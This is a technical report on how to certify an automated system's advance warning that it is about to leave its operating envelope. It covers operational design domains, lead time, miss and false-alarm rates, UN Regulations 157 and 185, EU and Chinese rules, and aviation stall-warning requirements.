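# Certifying an automated system's warning that it is about to leave its operating envelope

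## What an advance warning claims

Many automated systems operate safely only under certain conditions. A driving system may need a motorway and decent visibility; a landing system may need a clear view of the runway. When a system nears the limit of its conditions, safety depends on a warning that reaches a person or a backup early enough for them to act. To certify the warning, someone has to state how early and how reliably it comes, and give evidence for both. Most of the available evidence comes from road vehicles.

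A car is driving itself along a motorway at 100 km/h, about 28 metres a second, while the person behind the wheel reads. There is a bank of fog 280 metres ahead, where the cameras cannot pick out a stopped lorry in time to brake. The person has nearly ten seconds to take over if the car warns as soon as the fog comes into view, but no time if it warns only after the camera image has gone grey.

The *operating envelope* of this car is the set of conditions under which it can drive safely, whether or not anyone has written them down in full. The *exit* is the moment when conditions leave the envelope, which here is when the car enters the fog. A *monitor* is the component that watches the system or its surroundings and issues the warning. An *advance warning* comes early enough before the exit for a person or a backup to act, and the *lead time* is the time between the warning and the exit.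 The *fallback* is what happens after the warning, when either the person takes over or the car brings itself to a safer state. Regulators call the request to the driver a *transition demand*. If nobody takes over, the car performs what they call a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which may be a stop or another manoeuvre. Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain* gives the example of a vehicle that moves to a nearby roadside parking lot and waits.

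The warning's importance depends on whether the driver or the system is monitoring the road. The engineering body SAE grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020) point out in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* that the system takes over monitoring from the driver at Level 3 and above. Below Level 3, the driver still has to watch the road, and the warning serves as a backup.

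An advance warning can fail even as a second line of defence. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating nine crashes of Tesla cars in glare, fog or dust with the company's "Full Self-Driving" software engaged. Despite its name, the software is a driver-assistance system. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), it either did not detect that its cameras had degraded or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. In July the agency sent Tesla a follow-up letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which divides the seconds before a handover into intervals: from the obscurity coming into view to the system recognising it, from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage, from detection to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement.

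A warning's lead time is the time the driver has left once the system has recognised the hazard and sounded the alert. If fog is ten seconds away when it comes into view, and the system needs three seconds to recognise it and one more to sound the alert, the driver gets six seconds. Whether six is enough depends on the driver. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover research, defines the necessary time budget as the driver's takeover time plus a buffer the designer deliberately adds.

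### The written specification

Engineers have to write down a car's operating envelope before anyone can check the car against it. The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the written specification of the conditions under which an automated driving system is designed to operate.

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, puts this into mathematics. The starting point is a list of attributes of the surroundings and the vehicle, such as road type, presence of pedestrians and speed. Each attribute has a set of possible values, D₁ to Dₙ, and the operational domain is the set of all their combinations:

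OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

A specification is a finite list of statements about the attributes, joined by "and". Shakeri's example has three: the road is a motorway, there are no pedestrians, and the speed stays below 60 km/h. The ODD is then the part of the operational domain that makes all the statements true. (Shakeri reserves the name ODD for this set and calls the statements the ODD specification.) Monitoring takes the values that the sensors measure here and now, the current operational domain or COD, and evaluates the specification on them:

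COD ∈ ODD if and only if Spec(COD) is true

Read literally, this definition gives no advance warning, because a monitor that followed it exactly would report the fog on entering it. An advance warning could be built on it, though, since Shakeri also defines the same values for other places and future times. To warn T seconds ahead, a monitor has to evaluate the specification on predicted values for the place where the car will be by then, and the prediction can be wrong. Under ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard for writing ODDs, monitoring should forecast a coming boundary "with sufficient time buffer", but the standard gives no figure for the buffer and its scope excludes monitoring requirements.

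The formalization also needs a rule for attributes that the specification leaves out. Shakeri's basic assumption is permissive, meaning that the system may operate at any value of these attributes. The three-statement specification leaves out fog, so it is true on a pedestrian-free motorway at 50 km/h in dense fog, and the monitor gives no warning.

### Three kinds of exit

How early a monitor can warn depends mostly on how the exit comes about.

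Some boundaries are on a map or in a timetable, such as the junction where a motorway ends or the end of permitted hours at eight in the evening. The monitor has this information before the trip begins, and the lead time depends on distance and speed. To give 30 seconds' warning at 100 km/h, the car must warn about 830 metres before the junction. Positioning errors and stale data can make these warnings wrong. ISO classes roads, junctions and zones as fixed "scenery elements", but adds that their state can change, as when a bridge opens for ships. It also includes mobile work zones in this class, and last month's map will not show one set up this morning.

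A monitor can forecast changes in weather, light and traffic, with some error. It can therefore estimate the probability of an exit, and the estimate becomes more precise as the exit approaches. The designer must choose how high that probability should be before the monitor warns, which means trading lead time against false alarms. For example, ISO mentions that an ODD may allow up to two minutes of heavy rain. A monitor that warns as soon as heavy rain begins can give up to 120 seconds of lead time, but it raises a false alarm whenever the rain stops within two minutes. If it waits to see whether the rain stops, the lead time shrinks.

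Exits are hardest to warn of when they come from conditions that nobody listed. An *open environment* is one whose possible conditions nobody can list beforehand. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, use the term "open context" and trace the difficulty to complexity, unpredictability and change over time. The monitor has no attribute to test for an unlisted condition, so it can only pick up symptoms: the cameras detect objects at a shorter distance, two sensors disagree, or the image is an *out-of-distribution input*, one unlike the data on which a learned component was trained. Symptoms tend to appear once the condition has arrived, so there may be no lead time. NHTSA was right to ask Tesla to describe which reduced-visibility conditions its system cannot recognise, but Tesla can only describe those it has thought of.

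Fog can be a scheduled, forecast or unlisted condition. A timetable shows when a foggy stretch of road closes for the season, and a forecast may give an hour's notice of fog in the valley. Fog is unlisted if the car's makers never included visibility among the attributes of its operating envelope.

Researchers differ over how far designers can rule out exits. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* (Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) holds that a complete safety case must ensure that the vehicle will not exit its ODD. ISO assumes that no practical ODD definition covers everything the vehicle may meet, and therefore asks for fallback manoeuvres when an exit happens. The stricter demand looks achievable for map boundaries, since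 the car can decline a route. Under the permissive assumption it is also achievable for unlisted conditions, because an unlisted condition never takes the car out of its ODD. That is unhelpful, because the condition still takes the car out of its envelope.

### Right about the specification, wrong about the danger

*Setting AI in context* (2022), a case study on defining operational design domains (ODDs), describes the ODD as the region in which a level of safety is guaranteed. A system outside its ODD has no such guarantee but may still cope well, and a system may also fail inside its ODD.

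An experiment on aircraft landing gives an idea of how large the gap can be. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish between the conditions in the ODD, the inputs that resemble the training data, and the inputs the model gets right. They trained a neural network to find the runway in landing pictures. Its ODD included an approach cone from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles out and at most 4 degrees to either side, with limits on the descent angle and on the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. A monitor rejected every picture from outside the cone. The test set held 2,212 synthetic pictures, divided as follows (the last cell is the remainder):

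| Share of all pictures | Network wrong | Network right |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the cone, monitor rejects | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| Inside the cone, monitor accepts | 15.6% | 63.9% |

The monitor correctly identified whether the aircraft was inside the cone, using the position and attitude data that came with each picture. But the network's error rate, calculated from the table, was about 22% outside the cone and about 20% inside, so knowing that the aircraft had left the specified region was almost no help in predicting whether the network was about to be wrong. Two features of the test probably make this result look worse than it need be. The network had to place its box around the runway quite precisely to count as right, and the monitor checked only geometry because the pictures carried no weather data. A specification that more closely matched the network's actual weaknesses would better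 predict its errors.

An operating envelope is difficult to draw, partly because experts traditionally write the operational design domain (ODD) by hand early in development, before anyone can measure what the finished system does well. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes this practice and proposes deriving the ODD from data instead. This could capture dependencies between conditions that no expert thought to write down, although the data still cover only conditions that somebody has recorded.

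Because the operational design domain (ODD) can differ from the operating envelope, certification requires choosing which one "exit" refers to. An inspector can check an exit from the ODD against a document, but the danger to people comes from leaving the envelope. A certificate that covers only ODD exits therefore needs a separate argument that the ODD lies inside the envelope, which a monitor that reads the specification cannot provide.

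### The claim in three numbers

With the terms fixed, the claim to certify is short:

> If the system leaves its operating envelope, the probability that it gave no warning at least T seconds beforehand is at most e. False alarms occur at most f times an hour.

T is the required lead time, and e is an upper bound on the *miss rate*, the share of exits that come with no warning or with a warning less than T beforehand. A *false alarm* is a warning that no exit would have followed.

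If the claim leaves out any one of the numbers, a useless monitor can pass. Without T, an alert a tenth of a second before the fog counts as a success. Without e, the maker can point to a few well-timed warnings and ignore the exits that had none. Without f, a monitor that warns all the time passes because it never misses an exit. The claim also needs a limit on how long a warning stays valid, or one alert at the start of the journey would cover every exit on it. The numbers also trade off against each other, since a larger T means predicting further ahead, which leads to more misses or more false alarms with the same sensors.

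The value of e is an average over whatever exits the car happens to meet. Suppose that, of 100 exits, 90 are motorway ends, eight are due to weather and two are due to conditions nobody listed. If the monitor catches every motorway end but misses one weather exit and both unlisted ones, e is 3% overall but 100% for unlisted conditions. If the same car moves to a region with more unusual roads, e rises. A useful certificate therefore includes a separate e for each kind of exit, or at least a description of where the car will drive.

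A monitor that rarely raises a false alarm on any single check can still give mostly false warnings, because it checks often and exits from the operating envelope are rare. Suppose a car leaves its envelope once in every 100 hours of driving, and the monitor checks for an upcoming exit every ten seconds, or 360 times an hour. If a check raises a warning by mistake 0.1% of the time, the monitor produces 360 × 0.001 = 0.36 false alarms an hour. Even if it never misses an exit, it gives only 0.01 true warnings an hour, so the share of its warnings that are true is 0.01 / 0.37, or under 3%. Someone who drives an hour a day would get a false alarm about every three days and a true warning about every three months, and would have good reason to stop taking the warnings seriously.

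To make even half of the warnings true, the error rate per check would have to fall by a factor of 36, to roughly 0.003%. One could instead require three positive checks in a row. If mistakes at successive checks were independent, this would all but abolish false alarms, but it costs 20 seconds of lead time, and the fog in the first example was ten seconds away. Nor are the mistakes independent, since the low sun that confuses one check is usually still there at the next. (To be fair to the monitor, a run of mistakes from the same low sun would reach the driver as a single alarm, so 0.36 is on the high side.)

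### What a takeover hides

Both e and f are hard to measure on the road, because when a person responds to a warning by taking over, we can't observe what the system would have done. Suppose the car warns of fog, and the person takes the wheel, slows down and drives through without incident. The log of the drive can't show whether the warning prevented a crash with a stopped lorry or was a false alarm that the system would have managed fine without.

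If exit means exit from the ODD, some of this is recoverable, because the fog is there whoever is driving and someone can compare the measured visibility with the written limit afterwards. That comparison isn't possible if the fallback was to stop or leave the motorway, because then the car never reaches the fog. If exit means exit from the envelope, someone would have to know how the system would have driven, which no sensor recorded. An exit that the system failed to warn about leaves a trace only if it ends in a crash, so a count of known incidents is a poor guide to either number.

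The Tesla investigation presents the same problem in a case where the warning failed, and what a better warning would have done has to be estimated. NHTSA reports that Tesla analysed the nine crashes and concluded that an update to its detection of degraded cameras may have affected three of them. This is the manufacturer's estimate of what would have happened with the update, and it does not claim that the update would have prevented any of the crashes. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes, so the list of known failures may be incomplete.

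Recorded data avoid part of the problem. In the runway experiment, Dario and colleagues could run the network on every picture, including those the monitor rejected, and compare its answer with the known position of the runway. This works because nothing anyone does in response to a warning changes a recorded picture. In traffic, intervening changes what happens to the car, so the tester needs a simulation or a closed track where nobody intervenes.

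Evidence about T, e and f comes from warnings that aviation authorities have certified, from mathematical proofs, from tests of monitors on recorded data and in simulation, from experiments with language-model agents, from experiments that time drivers as they take over, and from the record of systems in use.

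## What approval rules require of a warning

In countries that use type approval, a manufacturer needs an authority's approval before it can sell a new model. A testing organisation, called the technical service, inspects the manufacturer's documents and a representative vehicle. A car that drives itself on the motorway and sometimes hands control back to a driver must meet *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). Its clauses on handover fix the lead time T for some exits but give no figure for the miss rate e or the false alarm rate f.

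The regulation covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself within its lane. Some cars can also change lanes. The regulation applies only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier separating opposing traffic. It entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to United Nations treaty records. The first version limited speed to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

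### From the warning to the stop

Under paragraph 5.4.1, the car must recognise "all situations" in which it needs to give control back to the driver. If "all" is read as a claim about the miss rate, it means e = 0, which no amount of testing can show. The manufacturer has to declare the types of situation that will trigger a transition demand. An inspector can check that list, but it will omit any condition that nobody thought of.

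How early the demand must come depends on the event:

- A *planned event* is one known in advance, for example when the driver switches the system on. The end of the motorway is the obvious case. The demand must come early enough that, if the driver never responds, the car stops before it gets there (5.4.2.1).
- An *unplanned event* is unknown in advance but "assumed as very likely in happening". The regulation's examples include road works, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling off a lorry. The demand need only come "upon detection" (5.4.2.2).
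- After a failure that stops the system from meeting the regulation, the demand must come immediately upon detection (5.4.2.3).

When a demand starts, the driver gets a visual signal plus a sound or a vibration, and any film or game on the car's own screens stops. The car keeps driving and may slow down, but it normally may not stop unless something such as a blocked lane requires it. Within four seconds, the warning must escalate and include something the driver can feel. The driver can end it by steering, or by taking hold of the wheel while the car confirms that he or she is paying attention.

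If the driver does nothing, the car begins the minimal risk manoeuvre, no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. It switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder for a very short time, for instance to rouse the driver with a jolt, or after a severe failure. After a severe failure, it may also begin the manoeuvre without waiting ten seconds.

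Ten seconds is a minimum, and paragraph 5.4.4.1 sets no maximum. The duty to stop in time implies a maximum for planned events, but not for unplanned ones. Whether drivers can cope in ten seconds has to be tested by experiment.

### How far ahead the car has to know

The planned-event clause can be turned into a distance. Let v be the speed in metres per second, and suppose the car holds it for the full ten seconds before braking at 4 m/s². From the demand to standstill it covers

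d = 10v + v² / (2 × 4)

metres, and takes 10 + v/4 seconds.

| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Braking distance | Total | Time to standstill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 14 s |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m | 17 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 19 s |

So a car at 130 km/h must identify the end of the motorway at least 524 metres ahead. If the manufacturer chooses gentler braking of 2 m/s², the car needs 687 metres. A car that slows down during the ten seconds needs less.

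The 19 seconds are the time until the car stops. A driver who takes over and continues at 130 km/h reaches the end of the motorway 14.5 seconds after the demand. If nobody takes over, the car stops before that point and so never leaves its operating envelope. That is a strong guarantee, although a stationary car on a motorway is also dangerous. The regulation therefore requires the car to stop where the risk is lowest among the places it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder if it can change lanes.

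A map is enough to meet this requirement at a fixed junction. If the boundary moves or appears overnight, the car needs either fresh data or sensors, and most of the figures above appear to leave sensors little margin.

### When the car finds out late

If a car travelling at 130 km/h first detects a hazard 200 metres ahead, it reaches the hazard in 5.5 seconds. The warning escalates 1.5 seconds before the car arrives, and the minimal risk manoeuvre may not start until 4.5 seconds after it arrives.

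If the hazard is a broken-down lorry, preventing a crash doesn't depend on the driver's response. Regardless of any transition demand, the car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which it may operate (5.2.4). Braking at 4 m/s² takes 163 metres, so the car can stop in time if it begins within a second, and it may brake harder in an emergency.

Fog is worse because it removes the ability the braking rule relies on. If the car holds its speed for the full ten seconds, the minimal risk manoeuvre begins 161 metres into the fog and ends 324 metres in. Throughout that stretch the system drives in conditions it may be unable to handle, and the regulation requires it to keep operating during the transition.

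The regulation requires the car to adapt its speed to the weather and allows it to slow during a demand, which would lengthen the warning. For the 200 metres to take ten seconds, a car at 130 km/h would have to brake steadily at about 3.2 m/s² from the moment it detected the fog. It would then enter the fog at 14 km/h, with motorway traffic coming up behind.

Alternatively, the car could drive more slowly from the start. With 200 metres of warning distance, the formula above allows a speed just under the regulation's original limit of 60 km/h. At that speed, a car that can detect every hazard at 200 metres can handle unplanned events the same way as planned ones, by waiting ten seconds and then braking gently to stop before the boundary. The United Nations later raised the limit to 130 km/h, and at that speed the car needs 2.6 times the distance to do this.

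In the earlier example, a car is doing 100 km/h with fog 280 metres ahead. If it issues the demand as soon as the fog comes into view and holds its speed, the minimal risk manoeuvre starts two metres before the fog and the car stops 94 metres inside it. If recognition and the alert together take four seconds, it stops 205 metres inside. The car could satisfy paragraph 5.4.2.2 in either case, because the duty to warn starts "upon detection" and the paragraph sets no limit on how long detection may take.

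The regulation can also be read more strictly. Paragraph 5.4.2 requires every transition demand to leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition to manual driving, and the definition of maximum operational speed makes it depend on what the sensors can do in the current conditions. An authority could therefore require a car that recognises fog late to drive slowly wherever fog is likely. This reading seems better for safety, but the regulation puts no number on "sufficient", so the manufacturer and the technical service have to agree on how much time is enough.

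### Which exits become predictable

Regulation 157 treats an exit from the operating envelope as predictable when the car already has the location or time of the exit in its data. Motorway ends are the clearest example, and a time-based boundary would also qualify. For these exits, the manufacturer has to design a lead time, which the authority can measure directly.

The regulation lists road construction and inclement weather as examples of unplanned events, so it treats them less strictly, even though a highway agency or weather service may have announced them in advance. One could argue that a car that downloads the announcement knows of the event in advance and must treat it as planned. If so, a manufacturer that buys traffic or weather data takes on a heavier duty than one that doesn't, which discourages manufacturers from buying data that could help them warn people early.

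Unlisted conditions fit neither definition, because they aren't known in advance and nobody has assumed them to be very likely. The general duty to recognise all handover situations still covers them, but a monitor can meet that duty only by detecting their symptoms.

The regulation does require one useful monitor of symptoms. A "self-check" must continuously look for system failures and check the sensors' detection range. Fog shortens that range, so the self-check could detect its effect even if nobody had listed fog as a condition. How much this helps depends on how the manufacturer implements it. In the regulation's example, the system passes if it has detected an object at the declared range or further at least once since the vehicle started. A car that detected a lorry at full range at eight in the morning would pass, but that is little evidence of how well its cameras work in fog at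 nine.

Under another clause, the driver can switch the system on only if "environmental and infrastructural conditions" allow it, and if they no longer do, the system must immediately issue a demand (6.2.3). That demand comes after the system has left its operating envelope, so it gives no lead time.

The approval rules barely address false alarms. A transition demand must not endanger the occupants or other road users (5.1.4), which rules out the most careless warnings. But an overly cautious manufacturer can still comply with the clauses on handover if the car demands one whenever a dark cloud appears, leaving the driver to take over unnecessarily.

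### Whether anyone is there to take over

The regulation also requires the car to monitor whether the driver is available to respond to a warning. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car issues a transition demand. It must also look for signs of availability such as blinking, deliberate head movement or use of the controls. Unless it has detected at least two different signs within the last 30 seconds, it must treat the driver as unavailable and give a distinctive warning. If that warning continues for 15 seconds, the car issues a transition demand.

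These allowances add up if a driver faints just after the last confirmation and the system uses all the time it is allowed. The system can take 30 seconds to detect that the driver is unresponsive, 15 more to issue the demand and another ten to start the manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, the car covers about two kilometres in those 55 seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop. This may be fine on a clear road inside the operating envelope, because the system is still driving competently. But if the envelope ends during that minute, the ten seconds after the demand offer no protection because the driver can't respond, and only the automatic stop is left.

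### What inspectors examine

The manufacturer demonstrates compliance with the handover clauses through both documents and driving tests. Annex 4 of the regulation governs the inspection of the manufacturer's safety approach, Annex 5 the track tests and Annex 6 the tests on public roads. The inspection matters particularly for conditions that the driving tests leave out. Rare weather is probably one of them, since a technical service can easily remove a lane marking from a track but can't arrange for fog.

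Much of the paperwork consists of the manufacturer's own declarations of which situations trigger a transition demand and which failures are severe enough to start a minimal risk manoeuvre at once. The manufacturer must also provide documented evidence to justify the signs it uses to judge whether the driver is available. This gives the inspector specific claims to question, but the inspector starts from the manufacturer's idea of what can go wrong.

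How many physical tests should stand behind each clause was a subject of negotiation in 2020. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2020), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises a proposal from the carmakers' association OICA to clarify Annex 5. The proposal sorted the track tests into three groups:

- physical tests that the technical service must always carry out;
- confirmation that the system meets the corresponding provisions, with at least one physical test per provision where the provision allows it, and further evidence as support;
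- additional scenarios, for which the manufacturer explains either why the car will not need to handle them or how it would behave.

One test per provision can show that a function exists, but it provides little evidence about the miss rate. A monitor that misses 30% of exits passes a single test 70% of the time, and passes all of three independent tests about a third of the time. The test track also favours the monitor, because the engineers know which exits are coming and can prepare for them.

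The handover clauses set no miss rate that such tests could check. Elsewhere the regulation shows that its drafters were quite willing to write exact criteria. If a slower vehicle cuts in, for instance, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds

v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference in speed, provided the other vehicle keeps its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. For a speed difference of 10 m/s, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds. An engineer can put two vehicles on a track and measure that. No comparable formula says how far ahead the car must recognise heavy rain. A formula of that kind would need a standard for heavy rain first, and a way to produce it on demand.

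### Regulation 185 and the turn to safety cases

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, one under each of two treaties. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as the first global regulations for such systems. UN Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 agreement, whose member countries recognise one another's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries that certify vehicles in other ways, such as the United States.

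Neither text can be used for approvals yet. In a notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. The global regulation will take longer, because it has to be incorporated into national rules. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start incorporating all or part of it, or to tell the forum why it cannot. A vote in Geneva therefore doesn't change what an American carmaker has to show.

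The method differs from Regulation 157's. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the drafts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case, and monitoring and reporting once vehicles are in use. The global text still asks for validation in simulation, on a track and in real traffic, along with a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the entire driving task, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

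A safety case could be an improvement for advance warnings. Regulation 157 has separate timing rules for planned events, unplanned events and failures, but its handover clauses set no miss rate for any of them. A safety case can set separate lead times and miss rates for motorway ends, rain and sensor faults, with evidence for each. It also suits vehicles that have no driver to warn. Its weakness is that a manufacturer might argue at length about its processes without committing to a number, and two authorities might accept quite different arguments.

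The meaning of "sufficient" in paragraph 7.3.2.14, which concerns testing of the fallback response, is disputed. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance that explains the word by the scope of the tests performed. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that the revised wording encourages manufacturers to describe why they chose their scenarios and to justify the total number. The revised wording also drops references to numbers of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size.

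There is a reasonable case for the change. According to the proposal, the variety of scenarios depends on the vehicle's purpose and ODD, so a single sample size would be too large for a parking shuttle and too small for a motorway lorry. But statistical methods don't require a single sample size. The authority could ask each manufacturer to state which miss rate its tests would have revealed. Without that figure, a manufacturer can write a fluent justification for either 20 successful handovers or 2,000, and the authority has no common scale for comparing them.

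The wider guidance document is still a draft. It is meant to explain the two regulations without adding obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes sections on defining an ODD, structuring a safety case and which occurrences to report. The forum may adopt a later version in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). If both timetables hold, Regulation 185 will have been in force for over a month by then.

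GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lists compromise changes to the drafting on operation outside the ODD. One replaces "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions", which fits the fog better, since a car caught in fog hasn't broken any rule. Another replaces "the ADS", meaning the whole automated driving system, with "an ADS feature". A car may have one feature for motorways and another for parking, each with its own ODD. Leaving the motorway then takes the car outside the motorway feature's ODD, and the warning has to concern the feature that is driving at the time.

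### What the vehicle records

The new rules rely on experience in service, so the data recorder becomes part of the evidence for a warning. Regulation 157 already lets the driver switch the system on only when its recorder is working. Recommendations summarised by GlobalAutoRegs also call for time-stamped entries for ODD exits and fallback responses. If one log held the times of the demand, the exit and the takeover, an analyst could calculate the lead time of each warning directly.

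The log would still contain only the exits the system recognised, so an independent source such as roadside weather data would have to supply the rest.

The length of the recording also matters. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a proposed amendment to the global regulation set image recording to run from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. The forum's working party later adopted a revised version, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If a car demands a handover and crashes ten seconds later, and the crash triggers the recording, a seven-second window opens three seconds after the demand. The time-stamped entries could still show when the demand came, but the images would not show what the cameras saw when the system decided to warn, which is what an investigator would most want to see. A longer window would be more likely to capture that moment, but it would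 also store more images of people on the road.

The same proposal set a deceleration of 4 m/s² in a table on fallback to a "mitigated risk condition", so the braking figure from Regulation 157 also appears in the new system.

### Driverless vehicles in the European Union

European Union law applies different rules to automated vehicles depending on whether a driver may have to take over. Regulation 157 covers cars that hand control back to a driver while the car is moving. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area or run a fixed route between two points, as well as automated valet parking.

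These vehicles issue no transition demand in traffic. Some have a driver's seat and a manual mode, but they may switch between manual and automated driving only at a standstill. An operator on board or at a remote site may request a minimal risk manoeuvre but may not drive the vehicle. The warning therefore goes mainly to the vehicle itself, whose "control strategy" covers its response on reaching an ODD boundary. It may slow down, stop or request remote intervention.

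A vehicle that doesn't have to wait for a driver needs only a much shorter warning. A shuttle at 50 km/h that brakes at 4 m/s² stops in 24 metres. If it first had to hold its speed for ten seconds while waiting for a driver, it would need 163 metres. The predefined area also helps, because its geographical limits can be mapped in advance and the vehicle can plan around them.

The Commission's definitions include fog, rain, shadows and sunlight among the disturbances a vehicle has to handle safely, and list heavy rain and low sun glaring into cameras as examples of critical scenarios. The manufacturer's application must explain how the design stays safe when conditions would exceed the ODD, and what triggers a request to an operator. However, the benchmark for "unreasonable risk" is a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations *within* the ODD. It doesn't establish how much risk is acceptable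 in the seconds after an exit, the period an advance warning is meant to address.

Until March 2026, approvals for driverless vehicles came under a small-series scheme with a limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) then amended the regulation for valet parking. The amendment is a step towards allowing unlimited numbers of vehicles with valet parking, and it adds technical requirements for the function, including a top speed of 30 km/h. At that speed the braking distance at 4 m/s² is under nine metres, so even a late warning leaves room to stop if the sensors can see a few car lengths ahead.

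Unusually, the amendment deals explicitly with mistaken exits. If the vehicle only appears to leave its ODD, for example because its position was briefly inaccurate, and then confirms that it is still inside, it may continue at once without entering the stopped state that normally ends a minimal risk manoeuvre. False alarms therefore cause little disruption, but the vehicle needs a reliable second check, since a position error could just as easily place it inside the boundary when it has left. After recognised damage or misuse, the vehicle must go straight to the stopped state without a second check.

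Approval authorities set the pass and fail criteria for the valet-parking tests, based on the Commission's requirements and scenarios. They can demand more of a system used in a multi-storey car park with steep ramps than of one used in an open field. Because authorities can set different criteria, the same parking system could pass with one authority and fail with another.

### China's standard

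China's mandatory rule, GB 44721:2026, applies to passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, GlobalAutoRegs reports. It appeared on 30 July 2026, the same day as the United Nations' notice on Regulation 185, and takes effect on 1 July 2027 for new types and a year later for all types.

For Level 3, the basic sequence resembles the one in Regulation 157. If the person who should take over fails to do so, the system must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. It must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, which Regulation 157 requires only of cars that go above 60 km/h.

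China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national rule builds on the draft global regulation and adds more detailed provisions, according to the meeting report that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces. A manufacturer preparing for both markets can probably reuse much of its safety case, but the same fallback may not pass in both.

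## Warnings already certified in aviation

Aviation authorities certify two kinds of warning against stricter numerical requirements than any in the road rules. The first is the stall warning in large passenger aircraft, for which the evidence comes from flight tests. The second is the alert that a satellite navigation position is no longer trustworthy. Most of the evidence for this alert comes from analysis, because the failures are too rare to count.

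### Stall warning

An aeroplane that slows down in level flight has to raise its nose to keep enough lift. This increases the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Past a critical angle, the air no longer follows the top of the wing, lift falls and the aeroplane stalls. The physics of the wing therefore determines this boundary of the operating envelope, and a small vane on the fuselage can measure how close the wing is to it.

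The European requirements for stall warnings are in *CS 25.201 Stall demonstration* (2016), published by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. When an aeroplane slows by no more than one knot per second, the warning must begin at least five knots or 5% above the stall speed, whichever is greater. The American rule, 14 CFR 25.207, sets the same margin in the copy on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints US regulations. The rule was still in force in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Title 14*.

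Five knots at one knot per second is five seconds of lead time. An aeroplane that stalls at 120 knots needs six knots, and so gets six seconds. If it loses speed twice as fast, the time halves. EASA therefore also requires demonstrations in which the pilot waits before recovering and must still prevent the stall:

| Condition | Loss of speed | Pilot's minimum wait after the warning starts |
|---|---|---|
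| Slowing turn at 1.5 g or more | at least 2 knots per second | 1 s |
| Ice on the aeroplane | up to 1 knot per second | 3 s |
| Ice, protection not yet working, usual type of warning | up to 1 knot per second | 1 s |
| Ice, protection not yet working, different type of warning | up to 1 knot per second | 3 s |

The longer wait in the last row makes sense, because a pilot may take longer to recognise an unfamiliar signal.

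The stall tests cover straight flight and turns banked at 30 degrees, with the engines idling and under power. Pilots fly them with flaps, landing gear and air brakes in every likely approved combination, at representative weights, and with the centre of gravity where recovery is hardest. In each test the pilot slows down until the aeroplane stalls, then recovers. An aeroplane counts as stalled when its nose drops and the pilot can't readily stop it, when it shakes hard enough to deter the pilot from slowing further, or when the control column is fully back and the nose stops rising.

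Since the pilot deliberately flies on past the warning, a single run records both the speed at which the warning began and the speed at which the aeroplane stalled. A driver's takeover hides the second of these. Engineers can then calculate the margin from the lift coefficient C_L, which measures how much lift the wing produces for its size at a given speed and air density. Lift is proportional to C_L × V², so for the same lift

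V_warning / V_stall = √(C_L at the stall / C_L at the warning)

A 5% speed margin means that the warning starts when the wing has reached about 91% of its lift coefficient at the stall.

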